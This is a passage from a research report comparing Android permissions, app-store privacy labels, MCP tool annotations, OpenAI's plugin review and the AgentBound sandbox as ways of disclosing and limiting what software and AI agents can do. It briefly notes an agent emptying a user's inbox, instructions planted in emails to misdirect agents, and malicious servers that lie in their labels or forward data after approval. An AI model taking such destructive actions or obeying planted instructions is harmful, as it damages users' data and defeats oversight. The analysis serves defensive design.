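Google also showed permission information to app developers. *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (Google, 2020) describes software that finds apps with similar functions and compares the permissions they request. If an app requests a permission that very few similar apps request, its developer sees a warning in the Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps. In one version of the warning, quoted in Vumetric's *Google's War on Android App Permissions, 60 Percent Successful* (2020), Google told the developer that fewer than 3% of similar apps used the permission, that users prefer apps with fewer requests, and that unnecessary requests could affect the app's visibility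 in the store.

Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*, report that developers removed permissions from 59% of the apps that received warnings. This happened across categories and in both popular and obscure apps. Some developers might have removed them without a warning, but probably not from 59% of the apps. The 19 developers whom Tahaei and colleagues interviewed rarely removed a permission once it was in an app. Warnings are well suited to the mistakes several of them had made, such as requesting extra permissions to avoid crashes when unsure what a permission covered, or including outside code that brought its own requests.

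The hint about visibility was also a mild threat from the company that runs the store, so the information alone may not explain the 59%. Still, this is the strongest evidence in the Android research that a disclosure can change what software is able to do. It reduced the permissions those apps declared for everyone who installed them, including people who never read permissions.

### Old approvals, new powers

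Android's permission groups reduce the number of dialogs, but they also let an app that has one permission gain others in the same group without asking the user. For example, if a user allows an app to read text messages so that it can pick up login codes, and an update adds the permission to send texts, Android grants it without a dialog because both permissions belong to the SMS group. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) give this example in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*. They tested the mechanism on Android 16 by installing simple apps, approving one permission, and then updating the apps to request another from the same group. In all nine groups they tested, the phone granted the second permission without notifying the user. The settings have only one switch per group, so a user who discovers the added permission can't revoke it without revoking the rest of the group.

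People judge a request by what the app is doing when they see it, and at that point the app could only read texts. This weakens the defense that the user approved the group. The old Android Market was stricter in this respect, since it held back automatic updates that requested more permissions.

Akanji and colleagues also compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had added a permission within a group they already requested. Very few of these apps were malware. The study counted changes in manifests, not how many users had already approved the group. For 23% of these apps, the two versions came from different app stores, so one may never have replaced the other on anyone's phone. The practice seems to have become rarer. The yearly count peaked at about 22,000 apps in 2016 and was below 3,000 in 2022–2024, although the yearly counts add up to less than the study's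 total.

Notifying users of such additions would place little burden on them. The researchers wrote an app that does this and ran it for 96 days on one phone with 214 apps. It detected 23 additions, about one every four days, some of them in apps with over a billion installations.

The same thing can happen with an AI agent. A user might approve "mail" when the connector can only search the inbox, and the approval would still apply after the vendor added a tool for sending. This can happen wherever an approval covers a category and someone else decides what the category includes.

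### What carries over to agents

People's tendency to judge a request by whether it fits the task should carry over to agents too. Someone who has asked for a summary of their inbox can see that a request to send mail doesn't fit, but only if they are paying attention when it appears. Android shows its dialogs only for an app that the person is using, whereas agents often work while their owners do something else. In this respect, agents are more like the apps that Wijesekera and colleagues found running with the screen off.

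Participants may have given Bonné and colleagues thoughtful reasons because the dialogs were rare. In Cao and colleagues' study, participants made about 21 permission decisions each in a month. An agent that asks before every action could require that many in one afternoon. Refusing a request might also halt the agent's whole job, whereas a phone app would often lose only a feature.

Explanations for permission requests are riskier with agents than with Android apps. An Android developer writes a reason once, and anyone can compare it with the app's behaviour. An agent's model can write a new reason for each request, and an attacker may influence the wording by planting instructions in an email. If reasons raise approval of agents' requests as much as they did in Elbitar and colleagues' experiment, a persuasive false reason could cause serious harm.

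Google's warnings to developers are the hardest part to copy. Every Android app chooses from the same fixed list of a few dozen sensitive permissions, so "fewer than 3% of similar apps use this" has a clear meaning. Developers of MCP servers name and define their own tools, and somebody would have to sort thousands of these into common categories before comparing them. Scopes are more promising, since a large mail service offers the same ones to every agent that connects to it. Such a service could tell an agent's developer that similar agents work without permission to send mail.

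## Privacy labels in the Apple and Google app stores

An Android permission controls whether an app can read someone's location, but not what the developer does with it afterwards, such as drawing a map or passing it to an advertiser. Privacy policies are meant to explain this, though hardly anyone reads them. Apple and Google now make developers summarise their use of data in a short standard label on each app's store page, similar to the one Kelley and colleagues tested. More than a million apps carry such a label, which probably makes this the largest trial of self-declared statements in plain language.

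### What developers have to state

Apple introduced its label in December 2020. Developers choose from 14 types of data, divided into 32 items, and six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. The label has three headings. "Data Used to Track You" covers data that can follow a person across different companies' apps and websites, "Data Linked to You" covers data connected to the person's identity, and "Data Not Linked to You" covers the rest. A developer who collects nothing can choose "Data Not Collected" instead.

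Google's version, the Data Safety section, took effect in July 2022. It lists 38 data types in 14 categories and separates data the app collects from data the developer shares with third parties. It also covers security, such as whether the app encrypts data when sending it.

"Collected" and "shared" have narrower meanings on these labels than a reader might expect. Both stores count data as collected only if it leaves the phone, and Google exempts data that a server processes only "ephemerally". Developers also don't have to list data as shared if it goes to a "service provider" working for them, if they have anonymised it, or if the user agreed to the transfer in a prominent dialog. A developer can therefore follow every rule and still omit transfers the user would want to know about. The stores wrote these definitions themselves, and according to *The death of privacy policies*, regulators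 sharply criticised the labels' design.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) points out that Apple does not validate the labels. Google tells developers that they alone are responsible for accurate declarations, though it blocks updates from developers who leave the form incomplete. For *See No Evil* (Caltrider, Pınarbaşı and Stopper, 2023), a Mozilla Foundation report, researchers asked Google how many apps it had checked for discrepancies and requested an example of enforcement. Google replied that it requires developers to correct inaccurate forms and that apps that don't comply are subject to enforcement, but it gave no number or example.

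Google removed the permission list from its app store when it introduced the Data Safety section, then restored the list after developers objected. Google generates the permission list from the app's manifest, so a developer can't hide a permission that the app requests, but no similar mechanism ties the Data Safety label to the app.

### How often the labels are wrong

Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, tested 4,986 popular free Android apps several times over a year. Their software explored each app for five minutes and recorded the operations the app called and its network traffic. In September 2023, 81% of the apps still in the store had at least one practice missing from their privacy label. By the researchers' count, 69% collected undeclared data and 44% shared it.

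The 69% figure is too high as a measure of rule-breaking, because the researchers counted data as collected whenever an app read it, even if the data never left the phone. Some of the undeclared data was also fairly trivial, such as the phone's temperature. The 44% figure is more reliable because it comes from network traffic, though some of that traffic may have gone to exempt service providers. Both figures could also miss anything an app does only after five minutes.

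Few developers fixed their labels. Between March and June 2023, the labels of 81 apps became fully accurate, while those of 72 accurate apps became inaccurate. By September, 225 apps had disappeared from the store. Of these, 213 had discrepancies in March, but they may have disappeared for other reasons.

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) recorded the traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps without interacting with them, and *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data they handled. Both found significant discrepancies, but neither sample represents the whole store well. Koch and colleagues' method misses any data an app sends only when somebody uses it. *Lalaine* overstates how common discrepancies are, since its researchers picked apps partly because their labels already disagreed with their privacy policies.

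"Data Not Collected" is the easiest label to test, and it often appears to be inaccurate. Ali and colleagues compared labels with privacy policies for 474,669 iPhone apps and found that 97% of the apps with this label had a policy indicating that they did collect data. They also cite a study of 1,759 apps in which 80% of those claiming to collect nothing contained at least one tracking library, which is third-party code that tracks users. Some of the libraries may have been inactive and some of the policies too broad, but these problems are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

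Google and outside researchers disagree about how far a privacy policy can be used to check an app's label. Caltrider and colleagues compared the two for 40 of the most popular Android apps and graded 16 "Poor", 15 "Needs Improvement" and 6 "OK", leaving three ungraded. Mozilla (2023) singled out TikTok and Twitter, which stated on their labels that they did not share data with third parties but described sharing it with advertisers in their policies. Google objected, in a statement quoted in WIRED's *You Can't Trust App Developers' Privacy Claims on Google Play*, that the researchers had compared company-wide policies with labels for single apps. The researchers answered that the developers themselves had linked to these policies on Google Play. Google's objection has merit for Minecraft, which linked only to Microsoft's general privacy statement.

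*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies between the privacy label and the privacy policy in 53% of popular mobile games and 61% of other apps. On average, a game's label listed only 24% of the kinds of data that its policy said were collected. Many developers use one policy for several games, so the researchers also compared each policy with the combined labels of all the games it covered. That share rose by only nine percentage points, so shared policies explain a small part of the gap.

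Policies can also overstate what an app does. Silva and colleagues found no trace in the games' code of many kinds of data that the policies mentioned, and they suspect that developers use broad wording to protect themselves. But the labels also seemed incomplete, because about 98% of the games they analysed contained code that could access location, while fewer than 40% of labels declared it. That code may never run, however, or may keep the result on the phone.

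The most recent figures come from *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026), which examined 6,051 Android apps and their privacy policies, collected in August and September 2025. The study used a language model to identify which of Google's 14 data categories each policy covered, then compared the result with the app's label, category by category.

| | Collection | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
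| Label and policy agree | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| In the policy but missing from the label | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| On the label but missing from the policy | 9.5% | 5.0% |

If the policies are right, labels understate much more often than they overstate, especially about sharing. The agreement in the top row is weaker than it looks, because often neither document mentions a category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

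Khatun and colleagues also report that over 90% of apps had at least one omission from the label. This figure is sensitive to mistakes by the language model. If the model misread a random 5% of categories, about half of all perfectly labelled apps would appear to contain an error, because each app is checked on 14 categories. The percentages in the table are less sensitive to such mistakes.

Developers sometimes over-report the data their apps collect. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compares the code of 20 apps with their labels, and uses Signal as an example of under-reporting and Instagram as an example of over-reporting. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues found both under-reporting and over-reporting among 1.1 million Android apps.

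### Why developers get them wrong

Studies of developers point mostly to confusion and neglect as the causes of inaccurate labels, though some developers probably do lie. *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers watched 12 iPhone developers create labels. Most made errors, such as forgetting data that third-party code collected. Developers often add such code for advertising or analytics without knowing exactly what it sends. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the discrepancies they found to third-party code and the other 41% to the app's own code.

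A developer who adds someone else's MCP server to an AI agent is in much the same position, because the agent's permission statement then has to cover tools the developer didn't write.

Alsahdi and colleagues emailed 7,000 iPhone developers, received 128 replies (1.8%) and interviewed 19 people. Developers again described third-party code as a black box. In small teams, one person interpreted the rules alone. In larger companies, managers and lawyers did this, so the people filling in the label were not the ones who knew the code. The response rate was low and most respondents worked alone, so the findings include little from the large companies behind the most popular apps. Android developers have complained of similar problems, and of Google changing its rules frequently.

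Labels also go out of date. Of 926,240 iPhone apps that Alsahdi and colleagues followed from 2021 to 2024, fewer than 6% changed their label, and most of those changed it only once. The changes usually reported more data, and about 42% added tracking to the label. However, they barely improved agreement with privacy policies. When developers changed the main headings, 11,596 labels moved closer to the app's policy and 9,942 moved further away.

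Apple's timing may have encouraged careless answers. Existing apps needed a label only when their developers released a new version, so a developer with an urgent bug fix had to fill in the form first. Alsahdi and colleagues suspect that these developers often chose "Data Not Collected" at first because it requires no further detail. More developers revised their labels after Apple announced "privacy manifests" in 2023. These files describe what an app's third-party code does with data. The increase suggests that better information from the makers of that code could help, though the announcement may only have reminded developers that the labels existed. *Matcha* (2024) presents a programming tool that helps developers build a Google label while they work on the app's code.

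### What people learn from them

Frik, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet for Android Telehealth App Users?*, tested whether a label makes people better informed. They showed 855 Americans the store description of one of ten medical apps and asked what data they expected it to collect and who would receive it. Then they showed them the app's Data Safety section, asked again, and checked the answers against recorded traffic from the same apps.

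After reading the label, 58% of participants felt more confident that they understood the app's practices, and 9% felt less confident. Their accuracy improved on some points and worsened on others. When an app collected financial information, the share of participants who did not expect it fell from 33% to 21%. For health information, that share rose from 10% to 17%. When analytics companies or advertisers received data, about six in ten participants did not expect it, both before and after reading the label. Google's label doesn't name the recipients, so participants could hardly have learned this from it.

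This result is discouraging because overconfident people may stop looking for better information. It also comes from unusually favourable conditions, in which the full label stayed on screen for at least 90 seconds. In interviews for *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), many participants never expanded the label's details. Frik and colleagues cite other interviews in which many iPhone users didn't know the labels existed. Some people in both sets of interviews thought the store had created the label, so they would trust a developer's unchecked claim as much as they trust Apple or Google.

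### Whether people download less

The best evidence that labels affect behaviour comes from *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023). The study starts with the 10,000 most-downloaded apps and compares each iPhone app with its Android version, which had no label at the time. This comparison cancels out anything that raised demand for both versions, such as a lockdown or a television advert. After an app's label appeared, weekly iPhone downloads fell by about 14% relative to Android, and revenue by about 15%.

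The differences between apps within that average are consistent with people responding to the labels. Downloads fell for apps whose labels reported tracking, but the change for other apps was not statistically significant. The most popular apps in each category lost fewer downloads, which fits the earlier Android experiments, where people used permission information mainly when they could switch to a similar app.

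Still, a 14% fall in downloads is surprisingly large. If only 17% of iPhone users looked at the label, as with Android's old permission list, most of them would have had to abandon the download. Another Apple policy may have contributed. In April 2021, during the study period, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. The rule affected only iPhones and did the most harm to apps that tracked people, partly because it made advertising to new customers harder. Downloads began to fall in the week the label appeared, which suggests the label had an effect, but the fall grew over the following weeks, and the tracking rule might explain some of that growth.

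Developers could also choose when to release the update that triggered the label, and Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found that developers timed updates strategically when their apps collected more intrusive data. Garg and Telang also found that disclosing sensitive data collection reduced demand. In Frik and colleagues' survey, however, the share of people who said they were likely to use the app fell only from 35% to 32%. Most of the studies found that labels put some people off, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

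If labels do reduce downloads and nobody checks them, developers gain by declaring less. Many of the developers who spoke to Alsahdi and colleagues saw the label as a way to market their app as privacy-friendly. Bian and colleagues found that apps from publicly listed companies declared 10 to 20 more items of data than equally popular apps from private companies. Listed companies may collect more data, or they may report more carefully because they face more scrutiny, in which case they may be losing downloads for reporting honestly.

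There is little evidence that privacy labels led developers to collect less data. Bian and colleagues assumed in their method that collection stayed the same, and in most of the label changes that Alsahdi and colleagues recorded, developers declared more collection. Google's private warnings to developers about unusual permissions seem to have worked better.

### Data collected and actions taken

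Both labels describe data, and neither has an entry for actions such as sending a message, deleting a file or spending money. An agent that can only read email and one that can also delete it could have identical labels, both listing emails as collected for "app functionality". Summer Yue could not have learned from an accurate label that OpenClaw could empty her inbox. The label for Shane Mac's finance agent would have listed financial information but not Slack. Google's rules might have exempted the agent's Slack post as a user-initiated transfer, because Mac had asked for the report.

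Unlike a privacy label, a list of permitted actions doesn't cover what the vendor does with data. A customer can't tell from "Read mail" whether the vendor keeps copies of the messages or passes them to another company, so an agent that handles private data needs a statement about both.

An agent's actions are easier to check than an app's use of data. Outsiders can sometimes see that a phone has sent a location to a developer's server, but they can't see whether the developer uses it for maps or for advertising. To delete an email or make a payment, an agent has to send a request to the mail service or the bank. The service or bank can record the request, compare it with what the vendor declared, and refuse it.

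## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are labels for a tool's actions, whereas app store labels cover what developers do with data. Since March 2025, the developer of an MCP server has been able to attach up to four annotations to each tool. They mark whether the tool only reads data, whether it can make destructive changes, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with external systems. Software can check the annotations before every call.

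### How an agent learns about its tools

An agent's model never contacts an MCP server itself. The program that runs the agent, known as the client, does so on its behalf.

1. The client asks the server for its tools, with a request named "tools/list".
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, the inputs it accepts and any labels.
3. The client passes the names, descriptions and inputs to the model, along with the user's request.
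4. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email.
5. The client runs the call, asks the user first or refuses. The labels can affect this decision.
6. The server's code does the work, and the client hands the result back to the model.

So the model chooses tools from their developer's account of them, and never sees the code.

The list in step 2 can depend on the agent's login. The July 2026 specification lets a server leave out tools that the agent's scopes don't cover (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a server does this, the list is a better guide to what the agent can do. Lists also no longer vary between connections, so two clients with the same access should see the same tools (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

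### Labelling two tools

Suppose the imaginary office assistant has a tool for searching mail and another for sending it. Their developer might label them like this.

| Label | Meaning of "true" | If omitted | search_mail | send_mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | true | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes can destroy something | true | not applicable | true |
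| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false | true | false |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties or content | true | debatable | true |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes data or systems, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. The labels on send_mail match these defaults, so its developer could have omitted all four without changing how a careful client treats it. A label gives such a client new information only when it makes a tool look safer, and those are the labels a dishonest developer would fake.

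Even with tools this simple, two of the answers are debatable. The Model Context Protocol project's documentation for its C# library contrasts destructive changes with ones that only add something, and sending an email arguably just adds a message to an inbox. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* instead require developers to mark irreversible sends as destructive. They also let developers set openWorldHint to "false" if a tool stays within one private account, which would cover search_mail. But anyone can put text into an inbox by sending an email, so a search can bring an attacker's instructions to the model. The Model Context Protocol blog advises clients to treat anything external as possibly untrusted, and acknowledges that "external" could mean outside the computer or outside the company's network.

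The label for whether a call can safely be repeated matters when a call fails halfway. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice but receives no acknowledgement, and may pay twice if it tries again. The client can learn of this risk from a label, but no label covers how to check whether the first payment went through or how to reverse the second. There is also no label for spending money, so deleting an old draft and paying a supplier $10,000 would both count as destructive.

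### The argument over untrusted labels

Reviewers of the original proposal disagreed about whether the labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful "if it could be trusted", but wondered what a client could do with a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

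As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines every tool annotation as a hint. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client determines how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server.

The rule therefore depends on which servers count as trusted. A company that runs its own MCP servers has good reason to believe their annotations, while someone who has just installed a stranger's server does not. But according to the Model Context Protocol blog, as of March 2026 most clients treated every installed server as trusted. This leaves the rule with little effect, because every server an agent uses has been installed.

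Because annotations can be false, they don't protect against a malicious developer, who can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. But an agent can also cause harm by misusing tools that work as described. When OpenClaw began emptying Summer Yue's inbox, the agent was at fault, not the mail service. An attacker who plants instructions in an email also relies on the agent misusing such tools. In these cases, an accurate label is useful if the client acts on it. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent picks a tool labelled as destructive, the client can show the user what the agent is about to delete.

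A client can also act on a warning that a tool is risky from any server, even an untrusted one. If the server labels a harmless tool as destructive, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. Such warnings would be redundant if every client followed the pessimistic defaults, but clients vary in how strictly they do so.

The MCP blog distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which the system enforces. It argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, a stronger control should be used instead, such as a sandbox or network controls. By that standard, a read-only label is a poor reason to skip a confirmation unless the client has reason to trust the developer. The label is still a reasonable input to a company's rule engine that also checks other evidence.

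### Who uses the labels

In March 2026, a year after the labels appeared, clients mostly used them to decide when to ask for confirmation. No client let users filter tools by label, and none showed the labels in its approval prompts, so a person deciding whether to allow a call couldn't see whether the developer had marked the tool as destructive.

The closest thing in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. They choose it once and don't have to read anything afterwards. It's encouraging that these users accepted a less capable agent in exchange, although the figure doesn't show how many of them needed write access.

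The annotations are little used partly because MCP's users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to put the agent in a sandbox, while large organisations want more than the four existing labels. When Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, reviewed an early draft of a larger set, he said it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently because of them. Whether a client would behave differently is a good test for any permission statement that software reads. Each of the four existing labels passes in principle, since a client could skip a confirmation, show a warning, retry a failed call or examine the output for planted instructions.

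An interest group with members from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering new labels. Its page on the Model Context Protocol site lists four draft proposals. One would let a client check in advance how a particular call would behave, which would help with a tool that can either read or delete depending on its inputs. Another would add labels for how sensitive or trustworthy a piece of data is, so that a client could, for example, keep private data away from tools that interact with outside systems. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI made this proposal after running into gaps while using MCP in their products. Under both proposals the server would still supply the labels, so neither answers Spahr-Summers's objection.

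### How many tools have labels

Three studies in 2026 counted labels, and their results are far apart.

| Sample | Servers | Tools | Tools with at least one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the official registry | 4,838 | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| Random draw of locally installed servers | 195 | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Popular servers on GitHub | 100 | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The top row comes from Trofimov and Novikov, who took a snapshot of the registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. Just over half returned any tools. One publisher, listed as pipeworx-io, accounts for much of the 74.0%. It runs 1,274 of the responding servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, each of which has all four labels. Without this publisher, the share of tools with at least one label falls from 74.0% to 52.8%, and the share with all four falls from 61.7% to 30.3%.

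The publisher's labels also follow a template. The most common combination in the full sample, on 39.9% of tools, marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and interacting with external systems. Without pipeworx-io's tools, that share drops to 7.3%, and the most common state is no label at all (47.2%). A template can still be accurate if the tools are alike, but tens of thousands of matching labels should not be counted as separate judgements by developers.

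The destructive label is set on 65.8% of all tools, but most of these tools are read-only, and the label has no meaning on a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive label that applies, and 3.1% are marked as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov found that these two figures barely change when the dominant publisher is excluded (11.7% and 3.2%).

The share of tools that can destroy something may be higher than 3.1%, since 26.0% of the sample has no labels. The specification counts unlabelled tools as destructive by default, so a client that followed it would have to treat at least 29% of the tools as possibly destructive, or about half if pipeworx-io is left out. If it asked for confirmation each time, users would see many prompts for harmless calls. This gives client developers a reason to ignore the default, but then unlabelled tools that really are destructive get no special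 treatment.

For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that people install on their own computers. He tried to start each one once, without fixing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two had unavailable packages. Among the working servers, 58.8% of tools had no label. One server offered no tools, and each of the other 194 labelled either all of its tools (72) or none (122).

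This all-or-nothing pattern suggests that the main obstacle is that developers don't know or care about labels, rather than that particular tools are hard to classify. It also makes the 58.8% less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools would suggest, because tools on the same server aren't independent. The largest server had 300 tools, so the opposite choice by its developer would have moved the figure by about 11 percentage points. Counting by server is safer, and 63% of servers had no labels, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 70%.

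The omission of servers that needed credentials is more serious, because they probably include many that connect to mail, calendars and payments, where labels matter most.

Afsar also tested 24 hand-picked servers, including official examples and popular projects, and found that only 41.5% of their tools lacked labels. He concludes that hand-picked samples make the situation look better than it is. But the third study also selected popular projects and found few labels. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 100 servers by ranking GitHub projects by stars. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools had labels, so about 82% lacked them. Some popular projects may be old enough to predate the labels. The researchers also searched for vulnerabilities in February 2026, so they probably collected the tools some months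 before the other two studies. With 100 servers, a few large ones could again have skewed the result.

These percentages all show that unlabelled tools are common once the dominant publisher is excluded, so a client can't rely on the labels being there. None of them is the rate for MCP as a whole, and all three studies counted labels without checking whether they were true.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

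The best evidence on whether annotations are truthful concerns tools' descriptions, which the same developers write. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It counts a tool's name and accepted inputs as part of its description because the model receives those too.

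Their definition has two parts. Let Φ stand for what a tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

Under this definition, a tool is inconsistent if its described function differs from what its code does, or if the code has an effect that the description omits. The function must match in both directions, so a tool is inconsistent if its description promises too much or is too vague to show what the tool does. For effects, only omissions count, so warning of an effect the code never has doesn't make a tool inconsistent.

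The researchers wrote a program called DCIChecker to apply this to thousands of tools. It collects each tool's main function, the functions it calls (up to three levels down) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then gives the code and the description to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and queries it twice, once on whether they are consistent and once on whether they are inconsistent. If the answers disagree, even about the kind of inconsistency, DCIChecker uses a further query to decide.

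The model is asked both whether a tool is consistent and whether it is inconsistent, because its answer depends heavily on the wording. On a hand-checked sample, the model missed more than half of the real inconsistencies when asked only the first question. When asked only the second, it found them all, but 21% of the inconsistencies it reported were false.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools it extracted, which gives the headline figure of 9.93%. However, 2,170 of the 19,200 had no description to compare with the code. DCIChecker flagged 11.2% of the 17,030 tools it could check, which is the better estimate of how often a description is wrong. Missing descriptions are also a problem, and 21% of all the tools had either a faulty description or none. Some developers may not have realised that MCP's Python library takes a tool's description from a comment in the code, and leaves it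 blank if there isn't one.

Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, or 38% of the 2,056 servers with anything to check. Just 183 servers, each with three or more inconsistent tools, account for 60% of the cases.

The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools by hand and found that the program was wrong about eight of the flagged tools and five of the passed ones. They report that it catches 97% of inconsistencies, but that figure holds only for a sample in which half the tools were flagged. In the full collection, far more tools passed than were flagged, so even a small error rate among the passed tools means many missed inconsistencies. If 2.5% of the 15,123 passed tools were inconsistent, as in the sample, the program missed about 380 inconsistent tools and caught about 83% of them overall. The true rate would then be around 13% of the tools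 it could check. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but 11.2% is more likely to be too low than too high.

About three quarters of the cases involve a mismatched function, most often a description that promises more than the code does (35% of all cases). Undisclosed side effects make up the other quarter, or just under 3% of the tools checked. Overclaiming can also be a safety problem, because some descriptions promise safeguards rather than ordinary features like the office assistant's room booking. A tool for submitting orders to the MAX exchange is described as having a prompt that "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. Another tool is described as running database queries "safely" but runs any command it receives. A third is described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploads the file to an outside company. A model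 choosing between several tools could prefer one of these because its description sounds safer.

Many of the errors look innocent. Developers change the code and forget to update the description, or they describe features they plan to add. The same habits would produce wrong labels.

### Review in OpenAI's directory

OpenAI checks labels before it lists a tool in its directory, which offers plugins for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A plugin can include an MCP server. Developers must explicitly set three of the four labels (read-only, destructive and reaching outside) to true or false for every tool, so the defaults for those three never apply. The fourth label, which says whether a tool is safe to repeat, isn't required.

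OpenAI's earlier rules, *Plugins*, also required a detailed written justification for each label, and the company later changed the submission form so that developers couldn't leave the justifications out (*App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*). Under the current guidelines, developers have to explain a label only when they appeal an automated finding, although OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still refer to justifications.

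Requiring developers to give a reason for a label probably made some of them think harder, but the reason wasn't evidence that the label was right. OpenAI also didn't let a reason override a label. If a server marked a tool as not read-only, describing the tool as "functionally read-only" on the form didn't change that. The developer had to correct the label on the server.

OpenAI reviews a plugin from the outside. It verifies the developer's identity, and its software connects to the server and imports the tool list. The developer supplies a test account with sample data, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automated checks on the tools, followed by review by a team. OpenAI can reject a plugin if its labels don't appear to match its tools' behaviour, and the earlier rules listed wrong or missing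 labels as a common cause of rejection. So the review does find mistakes, but several developers complained on OpenAI's forum that rejection emails didn't identify the faulty tool. One had received four rejections, each after a wait of one to two weeks. The submission site now lists problems tool by tool.

OpenAI's guidelines also require a separate tool, with its own description and labels, for each operation. This prohibits developers from offering one general tool that runs whatever operation the model specifies, where a single label would have to cover everything from a search to a deletion. The rule avoids much of the problem with descriptions like "Runs commands", at least for plugins in the directory.

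This kind of review should catch a missing label, a tool named "delete_note" with a read-only label, or a search that visibly changes something in the test account. It is much less likely to catch anything that happens on the developer's own computers. A mail tool could return the right search results and also keep a copy of every message, and the reviewer would see only the results. DCIChecker found hidden effects because it had access to the code, but OpenAI stores only the tool's definition, not a copy of the server. A dishonest developer could also make the server behave well for the test account, since the developer supplied that account.

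### When a tool changes after approval

OpenAI used to freeze a plugin's tool definitions when it approved the plugin. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer called jbrodriguez asked why a small change to a description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT, and was told he had to submit a new version for review. This strict rule gave developers a reason to put off correcting descriptions.

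OpenAI now scans each published server daily and compares its tools with the approved definitions. If a developer adds a tool, users can't use it until it passes automated checks. If a developer changes a tool's description, inputs or labels, the old definition stays in use until the new one passes. Deleted tools disappear at the next scan. In OpenAI's example, a developer adds a tool for creating notes and gives the search tool a new "folder" input. If only the note tool passes, users get it and keep the old version of the search tool.

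This defends against the kind of expansion described earlier, in which a chat tool gains an optional "also send to" field, because the new field wouldn't reach the model until OpenAI's software had approved the change. The old Android Market's rule on automatic updates was similar, except that the user made the decision.

However, the comparison covers only tool definitions, while calls go to the live server. OpenAI warns developers that changes to a server take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. It intends this as advice on keeping plugins working, but the same is true of malicious changes. If the developer of a search tool starts forwarding every message it finds to another company, the tool keeps its name, inputs and read-only label, so the next day's scan finds no difference. User reports might eventually lead OpenAI to investigate. An enforced manifest could block the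 outgoing connection if the server runs on the user's own computer, but it could not stop a remote server from forwarding messages it already has.

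## Manifests that the system enforces: AgentBound

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where they usually inherit all of the user's access. A server that looks up addresses on a map could also read the user's private files and send them anywhere. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies Android's approach to these servers. Each server comes with a manifest of the capabilities it needs, and a barrier around the server blocks any access the manifest doesn't list.

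One example in the AgentBound paper is a doctored Google Maps server. Its description looks ordinary, but one function builds a different internet address out of character codes and sends requests there instead of to Google. A reviewer could easily miss this, and the server's MCP labels would stay the same. But if the server can reach only Google's address, those requests fail even if nobody notices the malicious code.

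### From a capability to a folder

AgentBound has a short, fixed list of capabilities. They cover files, network connections, devices such as the camera, and a few other things such as location and the clipboard. They also cover running commands and reading environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and often include passwords. A manifest for a file server could look like this:

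```
{
  "description": "Reads and writes files for the user",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
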